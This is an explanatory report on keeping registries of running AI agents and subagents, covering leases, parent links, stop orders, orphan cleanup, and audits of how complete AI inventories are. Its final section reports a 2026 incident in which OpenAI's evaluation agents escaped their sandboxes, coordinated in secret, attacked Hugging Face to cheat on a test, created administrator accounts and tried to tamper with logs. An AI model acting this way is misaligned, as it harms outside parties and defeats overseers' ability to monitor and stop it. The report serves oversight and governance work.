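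Software can do most of the routine work. It can compare a new subagent's permissions with the approved terms, count how many subagents are running, refuse to contact a company that isn't on the list, and copy the terms into each new agent's instructions. Tallam's check on the whole chain of delegation would enforce part of this automatically, and software could write the registry entry at the same time. But someone has to decide whether a delivery company is trustworthy and whether a new kind of subagent is a good idea. Similarly, according to Mondaq's summary of the EDPB's opinion, a processor may recommend a sub-processor, but the controller makes the final decision.

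If the law also included a liability rule like Article 28's, the software firm would be liable to the furniture company for anything a hired delivery agent did wrong, which would give the firm a reason to keep its list of approved companies short. But liability would only provide compensation after a mistake, not a way to stop it.

### One order that passes through three companies

Suppose the order for 400 chairs reaches the delivery stage before anyone notices the mistake. One of the northern negotiators hires a delivery company's agent, which starts three booking agents, one each for lorries, a warehouse and a ferry. Because the chairs are coming from abroad, the ferry agent hires a customs broker's agent, which starts two more agents to prepare the documents.

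The software firm still has 25 agents on the order, the delivery company has 4 and the broker has 3, which makes 32. Unless the companies have agreed to share more, each of them can see roughly this:

| Company | What it knows | Where its knowledge ends |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture company | The order and its contract with the software firm | The purchasing agent |
| Software firm | Its own 25 agents, and which negotiator hired the delivery agent | The delivery agent |
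| Delivery company | Its own 4 agents, the software firm as its customer, and the broker's agent | The software firm above it and the broker's agent below it |
| Customs broker | Its own 3 agents and the delivery company as its customer | The delivery company above it |

Even if the software firm's inventory is perfect, it covers only 25 of the 32 agents, or 78%. When the furniture company asks the firm to stop everything, the firm can end those 25 at once. The other 7 keep booking lorries and preparing customs forms until the message reaches their operators.

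A rule like the EDPB's would give the furniture company the name, address and contact person for each of the three companies, with a description of what each does. DORA's ranks would put the software firm at 1, the delivery company at 2 and the broker at 3, although a firm might leave out the broker, arguing that customs forms aren't a material part of buying chairs. Neither list would include any agents, but the companies in a chain change much less often than the agents do, so a list of companies can stay accurate while thousands of agents come and go. Each company would then keep the inventory of its own agents.

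For these inventories to work together, the companies need to record each handover in the same way. The delivery company might record its agent's parent as entry 0017, the negotiator's number in the software firm's inventory, but 0017 could be a different agent in the delivery company's own inventory. To avoid this, the software firm could create a reference for the whole order and send it with the request. Unlike with LEIs, the delivery company and the broker wouldn't have to obtain a code from anybody. Each company would store the reference, the company it came from and any company it went to. The broker wouldn't need to see the £120 limit or even the furniture company's name.

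A stop order could then follow the same route. The software firm shuts down its 25 agents and sends the reference to the delivery company, which shuts down its 4 and forwards the reference to the broker. This could take seconds if software handles each step, but the lorry bookings and customs forms could continue for two more hours if the delivery company's only contact is a person who reads email every two hours. The contact person whom the EDPB asks for is adequate after a data breach, when a company has days to respond, but a registry of agents also needs an address that accepts stop orders automatically.

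The route also fails if a company in the middle drops out. If the delivery company's systems crash, the broker's three agents keep working for a customer that can't tell them to stop. If the furniture company had a full list of the companies in the chain, it could contact the broker directly and quote the reference. The broker would still want proof that a company it didn't know had the right to cancel the job. The furniture company could prove this by digitally signing the stop order, as long as the broker had received the matching public key with the original request.

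A chain of delegation can also return to a company already in it. Suppose the broker's agent hires a document-reading agent run by the software firm. The firm now has 26 agents working on the chair order, but it has recorded the last one under the broker instead of the furniture company. A search for the furniture company's agents would find only 25, and an instruction to stop those agents would leave the document-reading agent running on the firm's own computers. A search for the chair order's reference would find all 26.

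## How an entry is kept up to date

Searching for the order's reference finds all 26 of the software firm's agents only if every entry is right at the moment of the search. Agents start and end within minutes, so nobody can maintain such a list by hand. Engineers have worked on a similar problem since the early 1980s, because programs spread over several computers also start one another, crash and leave work running. An operator can borrow five rules from them:

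1. The software that starts an agent writes its entry.
2. An agent gets no credentials until it has an entry.
3. Each entry names the agent's parent.
4. An entry lapses unless somebody renews it.
5. The operator regularly compares the list with what is running.

### Writing the entry before the agent starts

An agent shouldn't write its own entry, because it may crash first or ignore the instruction. The software that starts agents (the launcher) already knows the parent, the task and the time. If every negotiator has to start through the launcher, it could work like this:

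1. The regional agent asks the launcher for a negotiator and supplies the task.
2. The launcher writes an entry with the status "starting". It takes the parent's identifier from the credentials on the request, so the regional agent can't name a different parent.
3. The service that issues credentials finds the entry and gives the negotiator its own passwords.
4. The launcher starts the negotiator and changes the status to "running".
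5. When the negotiator finishes, the launcher marks the entry as ended.

The entry should come before the start because, in the opposite order, a crash could leave an agent with no entry. If the launcher crashes between steps 2 and 4, the registry has only an entry with no agent, and that entry will soon lapse. *Remote Procedure Call* (Nelson, 1981), a doctoral thesis on programs that run procedures on other computers, uses the same rule. A computer must record which computer it is about to call before it sends the call, and the receiving computer must record the caller before it starts the work.

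At a large operator, late entries leave many agents off the list. If the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform run for ten minutes on average, 50 start every second. With the 30-second delay in the sample entry for a negotiator, 1,500 running agents, or 5%, would be missing from the list at any moment. Writing each entry before its agent starts closes this gap but delays the agent. If each write took 50 milliseconds, an order with three levels of agents would take 150 milliseconds longer.

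Some software already reports the events an operator would need. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, emits SubagentStart when a subagent starts and SubagentStop when it stops. An operator can attach its own program to either event, and that program could open and close registry entries. The events don't show what the subagent does in between, and a computer that loses power won't send SubagentStop. They also wouldn't cover an agent that a subagent started by calling another company's model directly.

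The credential check makes the launcher harder to avoid, because an agent started some other way has no password for the price database. Under Tallam's design, an action goes ahead only if every applicable control approves it, so a control that checked the registry for an entry would block an unlisted agent. But an agent that only reads public web pages needs no credentials, and a parent agent could share its own credentials with a child. Tying a credential to one running program makes sharing harder, though the parent could still submit the child's requests as its own.

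### Parent links and the order in which to stop agents

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many computers, already keeps parent links for the objects it manages. *Owners and Dependents* explains that each dependent object has an "owner reference" containing the owner's name and a unique identifier. Kubernetes usually fills this in automatically. The identifier is useful because names get reused. If the northern regional agent crashed and the firm started another one called "north", a parent field with only the name would assign the old agent's negotiators to the new one.

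These links let an administrator delete a whole branch at once. In Kubernetes, deleting a branch also stops its programs, because the system removes the containers (packaged running programs) that belonged to the deleted records.

Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes two ways to delete a branch. By default, the owner's record disappears immediately and Kubernetes cleans up the dependents afterwards. In "foreground" deletion, the owner's record stays visible, marked as being deleted, while Kubernetes deletes the dependents it has identified. Foreground deletion suits a stop order better, because a manager would see the chair order as "stopping" while its negotiators were still shutting down. With the default, the purchasing agent would disappear from the list while its negotiators were still buying chairs.

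According to Kubernetes, even foreground deletion can miss objects created while the owner is being deleted, because its list of dependents may not include them. A regional agent could likewise start a replacement negotiator just after the firm had looked up that agent's children. To prevent this, the firm should first refuse new entries for the order, then stop the agents from the top down, and then search for the order's reference again. If it stops the negotiators first, the regional agents may replace them.

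### Leases

If the launcher crashes along with the agent, it can't close the entry. The usual solution is a lease, an entry or permission that lapses at a set time unless somebody renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the method for computers that kept copies of files from a central server, since a copy could go out of date if somebody changed the original. With a ten-second lease, a workstation could use its copy for ten seconds without checking with the server, and the server wouldn't change the file during that time unless the workstation approved the change. If the workstation crashed, the server waited for the lease to run out and then made the change.

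With a lease, a registry can safely conclude that an agent's entry is no longer valid when the computer running the agent stops sending renewals. For example, each entry could be valid for 60 seconds, and the computer could send a renewal every 20 seconds. If the computer crashes, the renewals stop and the entry expires without anyone having to report the crash.

Kubernetes uses leases to tell which of its computers are available. According to Kubernetes' *Leases*, every computer has a lease object and regularly updates the time on it. An article on BestHub gives the defaults as a 40-second lease renewed every ten seconds. These leases show that a computer is running, but not that each program on it is running, so agents would need their own leases.

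A renewal also doesn't show that an agent is doing anything useful. Gray and Cheriton note that a workstation set to renew its leases in advance keeps renewing them even when idle. A negotiator waiting for a reply that will never come would also keep renewing and stay on the list. It should stay listed for the purpose of a stop order, since it is still running and might start buying again.

### What a 60-second lease costs

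Suppose again that 30,000 agents are running and last ten minutes on average. Fifty end every second. If they end without notice, each has renewed its lease ten seconds earlier on average, so its entry stays on the list for another 50 seconds. At any moment the registry therefore lists

50 × 50 = 2,500

agents that no longer exist. They make up 7.7% of the 32,500 entries, so correctness can't be better than 92.3%. The registry has to handle 30,000 / 20 = 1,500 renewals a second.

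More generally, if a lease lasts T seconds and the agent renews it every r seconds, the entry outlives the agent by s = T − r/2 seconds on average. If the mean life of an agent is L seconds, the stale share of the list is

s / (L + s)

The percentage of stale entries doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a small firm with the same lease would have the same percentage as Anthropic. The table shows the effect of changing the lease's length while still renewing it every third of that length.

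| Lease | Renewed every | An ended agent stays listed for | Stale entries | Share of the list | Renewals a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 s | 250 s | 12,500 | 29.4% | 300 |
| 60 s | 20 s | 50 s | 2,500 | 7.7% | 1,500 |
| 30 s | 10 s | 25 s | 1,250 | 4.0% | 3,000 |
| 6 s | 2 s | 5 s | 250 | 0.8% | 15,000 |

Halving the lease halves the number of stale entries and doubles the number of renewals. The agents' lifespan matters as much as the lease. With a 60-second lease, the stale share of the list would be 1.4% if agents last an hour and 45% if they last a minute. An operator therefore needs to know how long its agents usually run before choosing a sensible lease.

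These figures assume the worst case, in which no agent's ending is reported. If the launcher closes 95% of entries as soon as the agents finish, only 2.5 entries a second are left to expire. With the same 60-second lease, the registry would then list 125 dead agents, or 0.4%. Reporting normal endings adds much less load than shortening the lease. Kubernetes has a similar feature in early testing, in which one of its control programs gives up its lease when it exits so that a replacement doesn't have to wait for the lease to expire.

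Operators can also reduce the number of messages by having each computer renew everything it holds in a single request, as Gray and Cheriton advise. If each computer ran 25 agents and renewed them together, the registry would receive 60 messages a second instead of 1,500. *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, by Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, tests a related idea, grouping leases into "volumes". In a simulation based on records of web traffic, this cut the messages at servers by 40% compared with a standard scheme. However, a computer that renews its agents together might do so without checking that each is still running.

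Renewals can be very small because they don't need to repeat the whole entry. In *KEP-589*, a Kubernetes design proposal, a computer renews its lease on a fixed schedule but sends its full status only when something meaningful changes or when it hasn't sent one for a set period.

A lease can be too short to be useful. Gray and Cheriton calculate how long a holder can rely on a lease by subtracting both the time the message takes to arrive and an allowance for clocks that disagree. With a tenth of a second for the message and one second for the clocks, a 60-second lease gives the holder 58.9 seconds. The holder would have to treat a one-second lease as expired when it arrived.

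"Leases: An Efficient Fault-Tolerant Mechanism for Distributed File Cache Consistency" bases its choice of ten seconds on a test that doesn't transfer well to agents. It compares a mathematical model with a simulation based on one workstation's recorded file use while recompiling a program. Ten-second leases cut the messages needed to keep copies up to date by 90% compared with no leases. Total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases offered little further saving. An agent registry has no similar point where the savings level off. Doubling the lease and the renewal interval always halves the renewals and doubles the delay before an outdated entry expires, so the operator has to decide how much harm a minute's delay could do.

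### Network faults and registry outages

A lease can lapse while its agent is still running if renewal messages are lost. An agent that renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds has two chances to extend it, at 20 and 40 seconds, before a third renewal arrives just as the lease runs out. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, the chance of losing two in a row is 1 in 10,000, but at 1,500 renewals a second this would happen about nine times a minute. Renewing every ten seconds would give each agent five chances, and some agent would lose all five about once every 39 days. This would require twice as many renewals and slightly increase the number of stale entries, from 2,500 to 2,750.

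Messages tend to be lost many at a time. A broken connection might cut off a whole data centre for five minutes, and thousands of running agents would drop off the list at once. The registry should therefore mark a lapsed entry as "unconfirmed" and keep its address. Stop orders should still go to that address, since sending one to an agent that has already stopped costs almost nothing, while failing to send one to an agent that is still running could cost £48,000.

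If the firm makes each agent's credentials expire with its entry, it can also stop agents it can't reach. If the northern negotiators are cut off, the firm doesn't renew their leases, and within 60 seconds they can no longer use the price database or place orders that need those credentials. Gray and Cheriton's server did something similar for files that every workstation shared. It periodically renewed everyone's leases with one broadcast. To change a file, it left that file out of the next broadcast and waited for the leases on it to expire. It didn't need to contact the workstations about the change or keep a list of them.

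If leases also control credentials, a registry outage of more than a minute removes the permissions of all 30,000 agents, including any that are monitoring something important. The firm could instead issue credentials that last ten minutes and keep the 60-second lease for the entry alone. A short outage would then do little damage, but cutting off an unreachable agent could take ten minutes. The firm should prefer credentials that expire with the lease for agents that buy chairs, since a short pause there does little harm. Ten-minute credentials may be better for an agent that controls a factory's cooling system, where stopping halfway could be worse than running for a few more minutes without supervision.

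A registry outage would also affect new agents. If none could start without an entry, a two-minute outage at 50 starts a second would hold up 6,000 agents. The launcher could instead let them start and save their entries locally until the registry came back, but searches would miss them in the meantime. Paying for a second copy of the registry is probably better than accepting either problem.

To restart safely after a crash, Gray and Cheriton's server only had to remember the longest lease it had granted. It waited that long before changing any file, so every old lease had expired by then. An agent registry that had saved its entries could treat all of them as valid for 60 seconds after restarting. Agents that were still running would renew their entries within about 20 seconds, and the other entries would expire when the 60 seconds ended.

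Clock errors are rarer but can be dangerous. If an agent's clock runs slow, the agent may keep working after its lease has expired by the registry's clock. A fast clock only makes the agent renew too early. Having the price database check the credential's expiry is safer than relying on the agent's clock.

### Orphans

Nelson studied what happens when a computer crashes after asking other computers to do work. The work it asked for may continue with nobody left to receive the result. Nelson called this work an orphan and included work several steps down the chain, not just the crashed computer's direct requests. The thesis compares several ways to get rid of orphans, including one that Nelson credits to the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Suppose the computer running the northern regional agent crashes while its five negotiators keep going elsewhere:

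| Remedy | What would happen to the negotiators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | After restarting, the computer reads a saved list of the computers it had called and tells them to end its work, including any descendants | It can't reach a computer that is down or cut off |
| Expiration | Each negotiator inherits a time limit and ends when it runs out | A short limit ends useful work |
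| Reincarnation | The system declares a new period, and each computer that hears of it ends all work it was doing for others | It ends other customers' orders too |
| Gentle reincarnation | Each computer checks whether the callers are still there and ends only orphaned work | Checks can spread through the whole system |
| Lampson's postponed deadline | A negotiator whose time runs out asks its parent for more, and the request goes up the chain to the top | It needs extra messages |

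Nelson preferred extermination, with expiration as a fallback. Extermination adds almost no work in normal use, because the saved list names computers, not individual calls, and usually changes only when one computer calls another for the first time. Expiration works even when the network has failed, since each computer can end overdue work by itself, but the wait may be longer than the time limit. Nelson allowed one full interval for the work to expire, another for each computer to run its periodic check, and a margin for differences between clocks. With a five-minute interval, the firm would have to wait slightly more than ten minutes to be sure the work had ended.

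Nelson never built these orphan remedies, so the thesis has no measurements of how well they work, but they fit agents closely. Lampson's version is nearly a lease that can be renewed only while every parent in the chain is still running, and it would catch all five negotiators without anyone knowing where they were.

Tallam's rule for chains of delegation could do something similar automatically. For every member of the chain, it counts only permissions that have not expired. If the regional agent's permissions lapsed when it crashed, its negotiators would lose theirs too. But a network fault affecting only the regional agent would also disable five healthy negotiators.

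Some orphans are worth keeping, such as a negotiator that is about to agree a good price for the 40 chairs the company does want. Kubernetes lets an administrator delete an owner and leave its dependents running. Nelson's procedure for ending a process on one computer reassigns the process's children to the process's parent. The company could likewise make the purchasing agent the parent of the five negotiators. Their entries should also keep the old parent's identifier, so that an order to stop the northern branch still reaches them.

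### Tasks that change

A renewal shows that an agent is running but not that it is still doing the task in its entry. Suppose the furniture company decides halfway through to buy desks as well, and the purchasing agent tells its subagents. All 25 leases would stay valid even though every description might now be wrong.

If instructions pass through the launcher's software, it can update the entry whenever a parent sends a new task. It should add the new version and keep the old one, because an investigator may need to know what the negotiator's task was at 10:20. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (*AgentHub*, 2025) built a prototype registry with this kind of log, where publishers can add events but not remove them. They want agents to have states such as "active", "deprecated", "retired" and "revoked", each with a time and a reason, because an abandoned agent could otherwise leave an out-of-date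 entry that people still find and use. Their entries describe agents that people publish for reuse, so a registry of running agents would need a similar log for each instance.

*Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello and Polic, 2025), an internet draft, extends the idea of permanent records by calculating each record's identifier from its contents, so any change produces a different identifier. This protects well against someone secretly rewriting a description. But it would be a bad way to store the time of the last renewal, since 30,000 agents would generate 1,500 new identifiers every second. A registry could keep the task in permanent records and the running status in an ordinary database.

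If an agent drifts into a different task by itself, the launcher may not be told. Narrow permissions help to catch some of these changes. A negotiating agent that can contact only chair suppliers would have to request new credentials before buying desks, and the firm could then require a new task description. A change that needs no new permission, such as looking for 400 better chairs instead of 400 cheap ones, would go unnoticed.

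### Agents on other companies' services

Kubernetes does not allow an object to have a parent, or owner, in a different namespace. Namespaces are the separate areas into which administrators divide a system. If an object names an owner in another namespace, Kubernetes treats the owner as absent and may delete the object. A registry that copied this rule unchanged could wrongly treat the delivery company's agent as an orphan, because its parent is in the software firm's inventory.

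The software firm can avoid this by keeping a stand-in entry for the delivery agent in its own inventory, under the order's shared reference. The delivery company's entry would mark its agent as having an outside parent.

A lease is also useful here. The software firm could renew the delivery job every minute, and the delivery company could agree to end the work if the renewals stopped. The job would then end even if the software firm's systems had crashed and nobody could send a stop order. The delivery company would have to want this, though, because a network fault could cancel lorries it had already paid for. It might instead agree to pause new bookings and ask for instructions.

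A negotiator that starts an agent through another company's model is harder to handle, because that company may not keep an inventory the firm can use. The firm can send all requests to model providers through its own software, which writes the stand-in entry before passing on the request, following Nelson's rule of recording the outside computer before calling it. To stop the agent, the firm can block further requests and cancel the key through which it pays for the model, but the provider may continue work it has already accepted.

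### Comparing the list with what is running

Leases remove entries whose agents are gone. They can't find an agent that never had an entry, so the firm also has to check what its computers are running. It can mark an entry as ended if the agent is gone, but when it finds an agent with no entry, it has to choose between adding one and shutting the agent down.

Kubernetes runs software on each computer that checks for unused containers every minute. The software also removes containers it cannot identify. But it cleans up only the containers that Kubernetes manages, so it won't remove a program started outside the system. Finding agents on computers that nobody thought to check takes other methods.

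A comparison can also raise false alarms because the two lists come from slightly different times. With 50 agents starting and 50 ending every second, a two-second gap between reading the registry and reading the computers would produce about 200 apparent errors, half missing entries and half dead ones. The firm should act only on differences that remain in a second comparison. If it shut down every unlisted agent after one comparison, it could stop about 100 healthy ones each time.

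The other difficulty is that a computer lists the programs it is running, not the agents inside them. All 25 agents buying chairs could run inside a single program, and the list would look the same if five of those agents had no registry entries. The agent software would have to report how many contexts it was running, and the firm could check that number against the bills from its model provider.

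### What has been measured

The published measurements of agent registries give very little information about whether entries stay up to date. Pautsch and colleagues used a language model as a judge to test how well their prototype helped people find a suitable agent. They leave response time, storage growth and scalability to future work. Tallam's microsecond timings measure how long it takes to decide whether to allow an action, and don't include writing or renewing a registry entry.

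The many figures Raskar and colleagues give for NANDA are design goals. They want each section of the index to support 10,000 updates a second. The example with a 60-second lease would need 1,600 updates a second (1,500 renewals, 50 new entries and 50 closures), so a single section that met this goal could handle it. They also want changes to reach the whole world in less than a second, but in their summary they rate the part of the design that deals with changing addresses as only partly finished.

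Readers can also add to the delay by relying on saved copies. In NANDA, each address comes with a time-to-live, which is how long someone may keep a copy before looking it up again. It is 30 to 60 seconds for the fastest-changing addresses and one to six hours for fixed ones. Unlike a lease, a time-to-live doesn't usually promise that the information won't change in the meantime, as Gray and Cheriton point out about internet domain names. A manager who relied on a six-hour-old copy could send a stop order to the wrong address even if the registry was up to date, so anyone sending a stop order should read the registry itself.

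Without waiting for published results, an operator could start a few harmless test agents each day, kill them without warning, and time how long the registry takes to detect that they are gone. The same test would show whether their subagents stopped too.

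## How many agents existing inventories miss

An operator can test its own registry, but the evidence on how much a typical inventory misses is weaker. Security companies have announced what their scanners found, IBM has surveyed executives, and auditors have examined government lists of AI systems.

### A company with 300 approved agents and 18,000 on its computers

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, reported the largest gap. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened a product launch in September by describing a Fortune 500 customer that had approved 300 AI agents. CrowdStrike's scanner found 18,000 when the customer switched it on in August. At face value, the customer's list was 1.7% complete (300/18,000).

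The scan counted agents differently from the furniture example. CrowdStrike's software runs on employees' computers, and CrowdStrike (2026) advertises a live inventory of every "running and dormant" agent on Windows and macOS. Some of the 18,000 may therefore be programs that were installed but are no longer used, although Columbus describes them all as active. The 18,000 included coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. CrowdStrike doesn't say in its announcement whether a copy of Claude Code that has started 30 subagents counts as one agent or 31.

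It is also unclear whether the 300 approvals were for individual agents or for whole products. If the customer had approved 300 products with 60 users each, it would have approved all 18,000 agents. That is an extreme case, but CrowdStrike wouldn't say how many of the other 17,700 were "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without permission.

The scan could also have missed many agents, because scanning laptops doesn't detect agents that run on cloud servers. In the furniture example, all 25 agents run on the software firm's computers, so a scan of the furniture company's laptops would find none of them.

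A single case from a seller can't show a rate, even with clear definitions. CrowdStrike chose which customer to talk about, and one with a nearly complete list would have done little to sell the scanner. To estimate a rate, CrowdStrike would have to publish the results for every customer that tried the scanner, or for a random sample of them.

Agent counts are also hard to compare. CrowdStrike also puts the number of agents at roughly 90 per employee, citing outside research that it doesn't identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far fewer than almost any Fortune 500 company has. Either the two figures measure different things, or CrowdStrike's example of a customer with many agents has unusually few for its number of employees.

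### What the IBM survey measured

A more widely used figure is that fewer than one in five organisations have a complete, current inventory of their AI systems. It appears, for example, in Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents*, an article about the launch of a product for finding agents.

The exact figure, 18%, comes from the IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026), which reports on a survey the institute ran with the Dubai Future Foundation in late 2025 and early 2026. The survey covered 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries, all with some responsibility for AI. IBM doesn't print the question. It describes the 18% as maintaining a "complete" inventory in the summary but a "current" one in the main text. These differ, since a company that enters every agent a month late may have a complete list of last month's agents and no record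 of today's.

The survey covered AI in general. IBM counts models, assistants, agents and automated workflows as AI assets, so an organisation that had listed every agent could still fail the test by forgetting an old forecasting model.

The bigger problem is that 18% is the share of organisations with a complete inventory, not the share of agents listed. A firm that lists 990 of its 1,000 agents and a firm that lists only 10 of its 1,000 both have incomplete inventories. If all the organisations had the same number of agents, the same 18% result could mean that inventories miss 0.8% of agents overall, if the other 82% of organisations resembled the first firm, or 81%, if they resembled the second.

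The executives were also assessing their own organisations. An executive who doesn't know about a missing agent will probably say the inventory is complete, so the true share may be lower than 18%. In the same survey, 27% of organisations said they knew where they were using AI, so some executives thought they knew without having a current list. IBM also has an interest in the result, because it sells software for governing AI and the report recommends buying this kind of software. The survey is reasonable evidence that most large organisations don't trust their own lists, but it doesn't measure how many agents those lists miss.

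### What auditors found in government inventories

The Government Accountability Office audits US federal agencies for Congress and does not sell scanning tools. Its government-wide audit in 2023 found that five agencies had given comprehensive information about every AI use they reported, while the other 15 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Two agencies had listed items they later decided were not AI. Most of these faults concern the correctness of the entries, so an agency could have passed by filling in every field for the systems it listed, even if it had left others out.

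GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS, checked for uses of AI missing from the agency's internal inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. The auditors searched other documents for unlisted AI and then interviewed the officials responsible. They found no entries for several tools with AI features that the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the listed uses lacked information on how they would benefit the agency. GAO doesn't estimate how many uses the inventory missed.

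The AI uses that the IRS recorded late allow a rough estimate of how complete its first list was. That list, from August 2022, had 10 uses. GAO counted 43 others that had begun before then but that the IRS added to its internal inventory only in 2023 or later. If all 43 belonged on the first list, it contained 10 of at least 53 uses, or at most 19%. The true figure could be higher, because agencies may leave sensitive systems and some research off their public lists, and because the IRS later split some entries into several. But this is a better estimate than CrowdStrike's 1.7%, since the IRS compiled both lists and GAO explains what an entry covers.

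Some systems were added to the inventory long after work on them began. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system for spotting possible insider threats among people who use its computers, and entered it in the inventory 31 months later. Officials blamed changing definitions of AI and the time it took to tell staff about the inventory requirement.

Public inventories can list far fewer AI uses than agencies record internally. In December 2024, the IRS had 107 uses in its internal inventory and 49 in its public one, or 46%. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*, and released its first in March 2026 with seven entries. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency kept an internal list in 2024 but didn't publish it, citing staff turnover and a lack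 of documentation. That year a senator asked why the agency hadn't reported its use of AI to detect fraud, which it had already acknowledged in public.

At 11 federal agencies that GAO reviewed, the number of reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such a rise can happen because agencies use more AI or because they get better at listing what they already had. Both happened at the IRS, where 84 of the 126 uses had begun since June 2022. If a registry of agents doubled in a year, the increase would be just as hard to interpret.

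These audits are the best available evidence on how well large organisations list their AI, because the auditors could question officials and read internal records. They don't give the share of agents missed, because the IRS counts uses of AI rather than agents, and defines a use as applying AI to one business need, however many models that involves.

### Estimating the agents on neither list

Researchers can't tell from one list alone how many agents it leaves out, but they can estimate the number by checking how many of its agents also appear on a second list, as long as nobody used one list to compile the other. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark some fish and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

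Suppose a firm's registry lists 400 agents, a scan finds 500, and 250 appear in both. The scan found 250 of the 400 registered agents, or 62.5%. If it finds unregistered agents just as easily, then the 500 it found are 62.5% of all the agents running, and the total is

400 × 500 / 250 = 800

The two lists together contain 400 + 500 − 250 = 650 different agents, so about 150 of the estimated 800 are on neither. The registry's completeness is 400/800, or 50%. If the firm had assumed that every agent was on at least one list, it would have calculated 400/650, or 62%.

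If every agent has the same chance of turning up in the scan, luck will usually move this estimate by no more than about 40 in either direction. The error can be much larger if that assumption is false. Suppose another 200 unregistered agents run on employees' home computers, which the scan can't reach. The firm now has 1,000 agents, but the estimate is still 800 because the two lists and their overlap haven't changed. Anyone who avoids a registry on purpose is also likely to avoid a scan, so the formula is least reliable for the agents an overseer most wants to find.

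Two lists can also miss the same agents by accident. Express Computer describes scanners from Salesforce that find agents on the platforms a company has connected, including Amazon's and Google's, and enter them in a registry. To add an agent that the company built itself, someone has to supply its web address. If a team builds its own agent and tells nobody, the scanners won't find it and it won't be in the registry.

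Automatic registration makes a registry more complete but spoils the estimate. In CrowdStrike's demonstration, the scanner found an engineer's agent and registered it without any human involvement. If the firm in this example did the same, its registry would grow to 650 agents and include all 500 from the scan. The formula would then give

650 × 500 / 500 = 650

and the 150 agents on neither list would seem to disappear. The firm should therefore make the estimate before it adds the scan's results to the registry.

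Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the two lists use different names for 50 of the agents they share, the firm will find only 200 matches and calculate a total of 1,000. Federal inventories would be especially prone to this, because their entries had no permanent identifiers. Entries for agents that have ended also inflate the estimate. If 40 of the 400 registered agents had already ended, removing them first would lower the estimate to 360 × 500 / 250 = 720. Short-lived agents have the same effect if the firm compiles the two lists at different times.

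CrowdStrike's customer could make this estimate if it knew how many of its 300 approved agents were among the 18,000 that the scan found. Columbus subtracts 300 from 18,000, which assumes that the scan found all 300. In that case the formula gives a total of 18,000, which suggests that the scan missed nothing. If the scan found only 150 of the approved agents, the estimate would be 36,000.

A third list would help to show whether the first two have the same gaps. Suppose the firm's bill from a model provider identifies 100 agents. If 150 of the firm's 800 agents (19%) are on neither list and the bill is a fair sample, about 19 of those 100 should be on neither list. If 40 are, the firm has more unlisted agents than it thought. Even this check would miss agents that employees pay for themselves.

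### The July attack on Hugging Face

A list of agents is most useful when it includes agents that nobody knew existed. But in two of the best-documented incidents of 2026, OpenAI had started the agents itself, and the problem was mostly that it didn't know what they were doing.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to cheat on the test.

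Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the researchers work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI, but the company asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The evidence on what OpenAI's staff knew before and after that week therefore comes mainly from the company's own technical report.

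In that report, OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on a shared server and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the evaluation, which they found was using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled the server, responders discovered that somebody had taken control of it and shut it down. Incident response leaders still didn't understand the importance of the messages, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

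The attack on Hugging Face's systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received another internal alert on 19 July and connected its own agents to the attack the next day, a week after it had ended.

Suppose OpenAI had kept a perfect registry. On 27 June, each agent's entry would have correctly listed OpenAI as the principal, the security test as the task and "running" as the status. The responders already knew most of this, because they had traced the alert to the right evaluation. They needed to know how serious the agents' behaviour was, and they needed a rule requiring someone to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

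The parent field, which records which agent started which, would have been misleading too. According to Axios, the agent that created the message board began to run out of computing budget and handed its work to a new agent with more, which then assigned jobs to the others. Because the new agent hadn't started the others, the registry would have shown them as separate agents in a test, and an order to stop the new agent's descendants wouldn't have reached the agents it was directing. OpenAI instead stopped the whole evaluation, which didn't require knowing which agents were working together.

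A better inventory could have helped OpenAI shut down the models behind the attack. By 23 July, its staff had reported that all work involving that family of models had stopped. On 29 July, they found and shut down a little-used checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that they had missed. An inventory that linked every running job to its model might have revealed it six days earlier. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts and six groups of running programs that the agents had created. A list of what OpenAI had started would not have included these, so OpenAI would still have had to check what was running.

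Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation, and a public record linking that name to an urgent contact at OpenAI could have saved it some time. Identifiers that agents present to others would have helped less, because these agents used other people's credentials. They also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt (2026), so a registry would have been useful as evidence only if the agents couldn't write to it.

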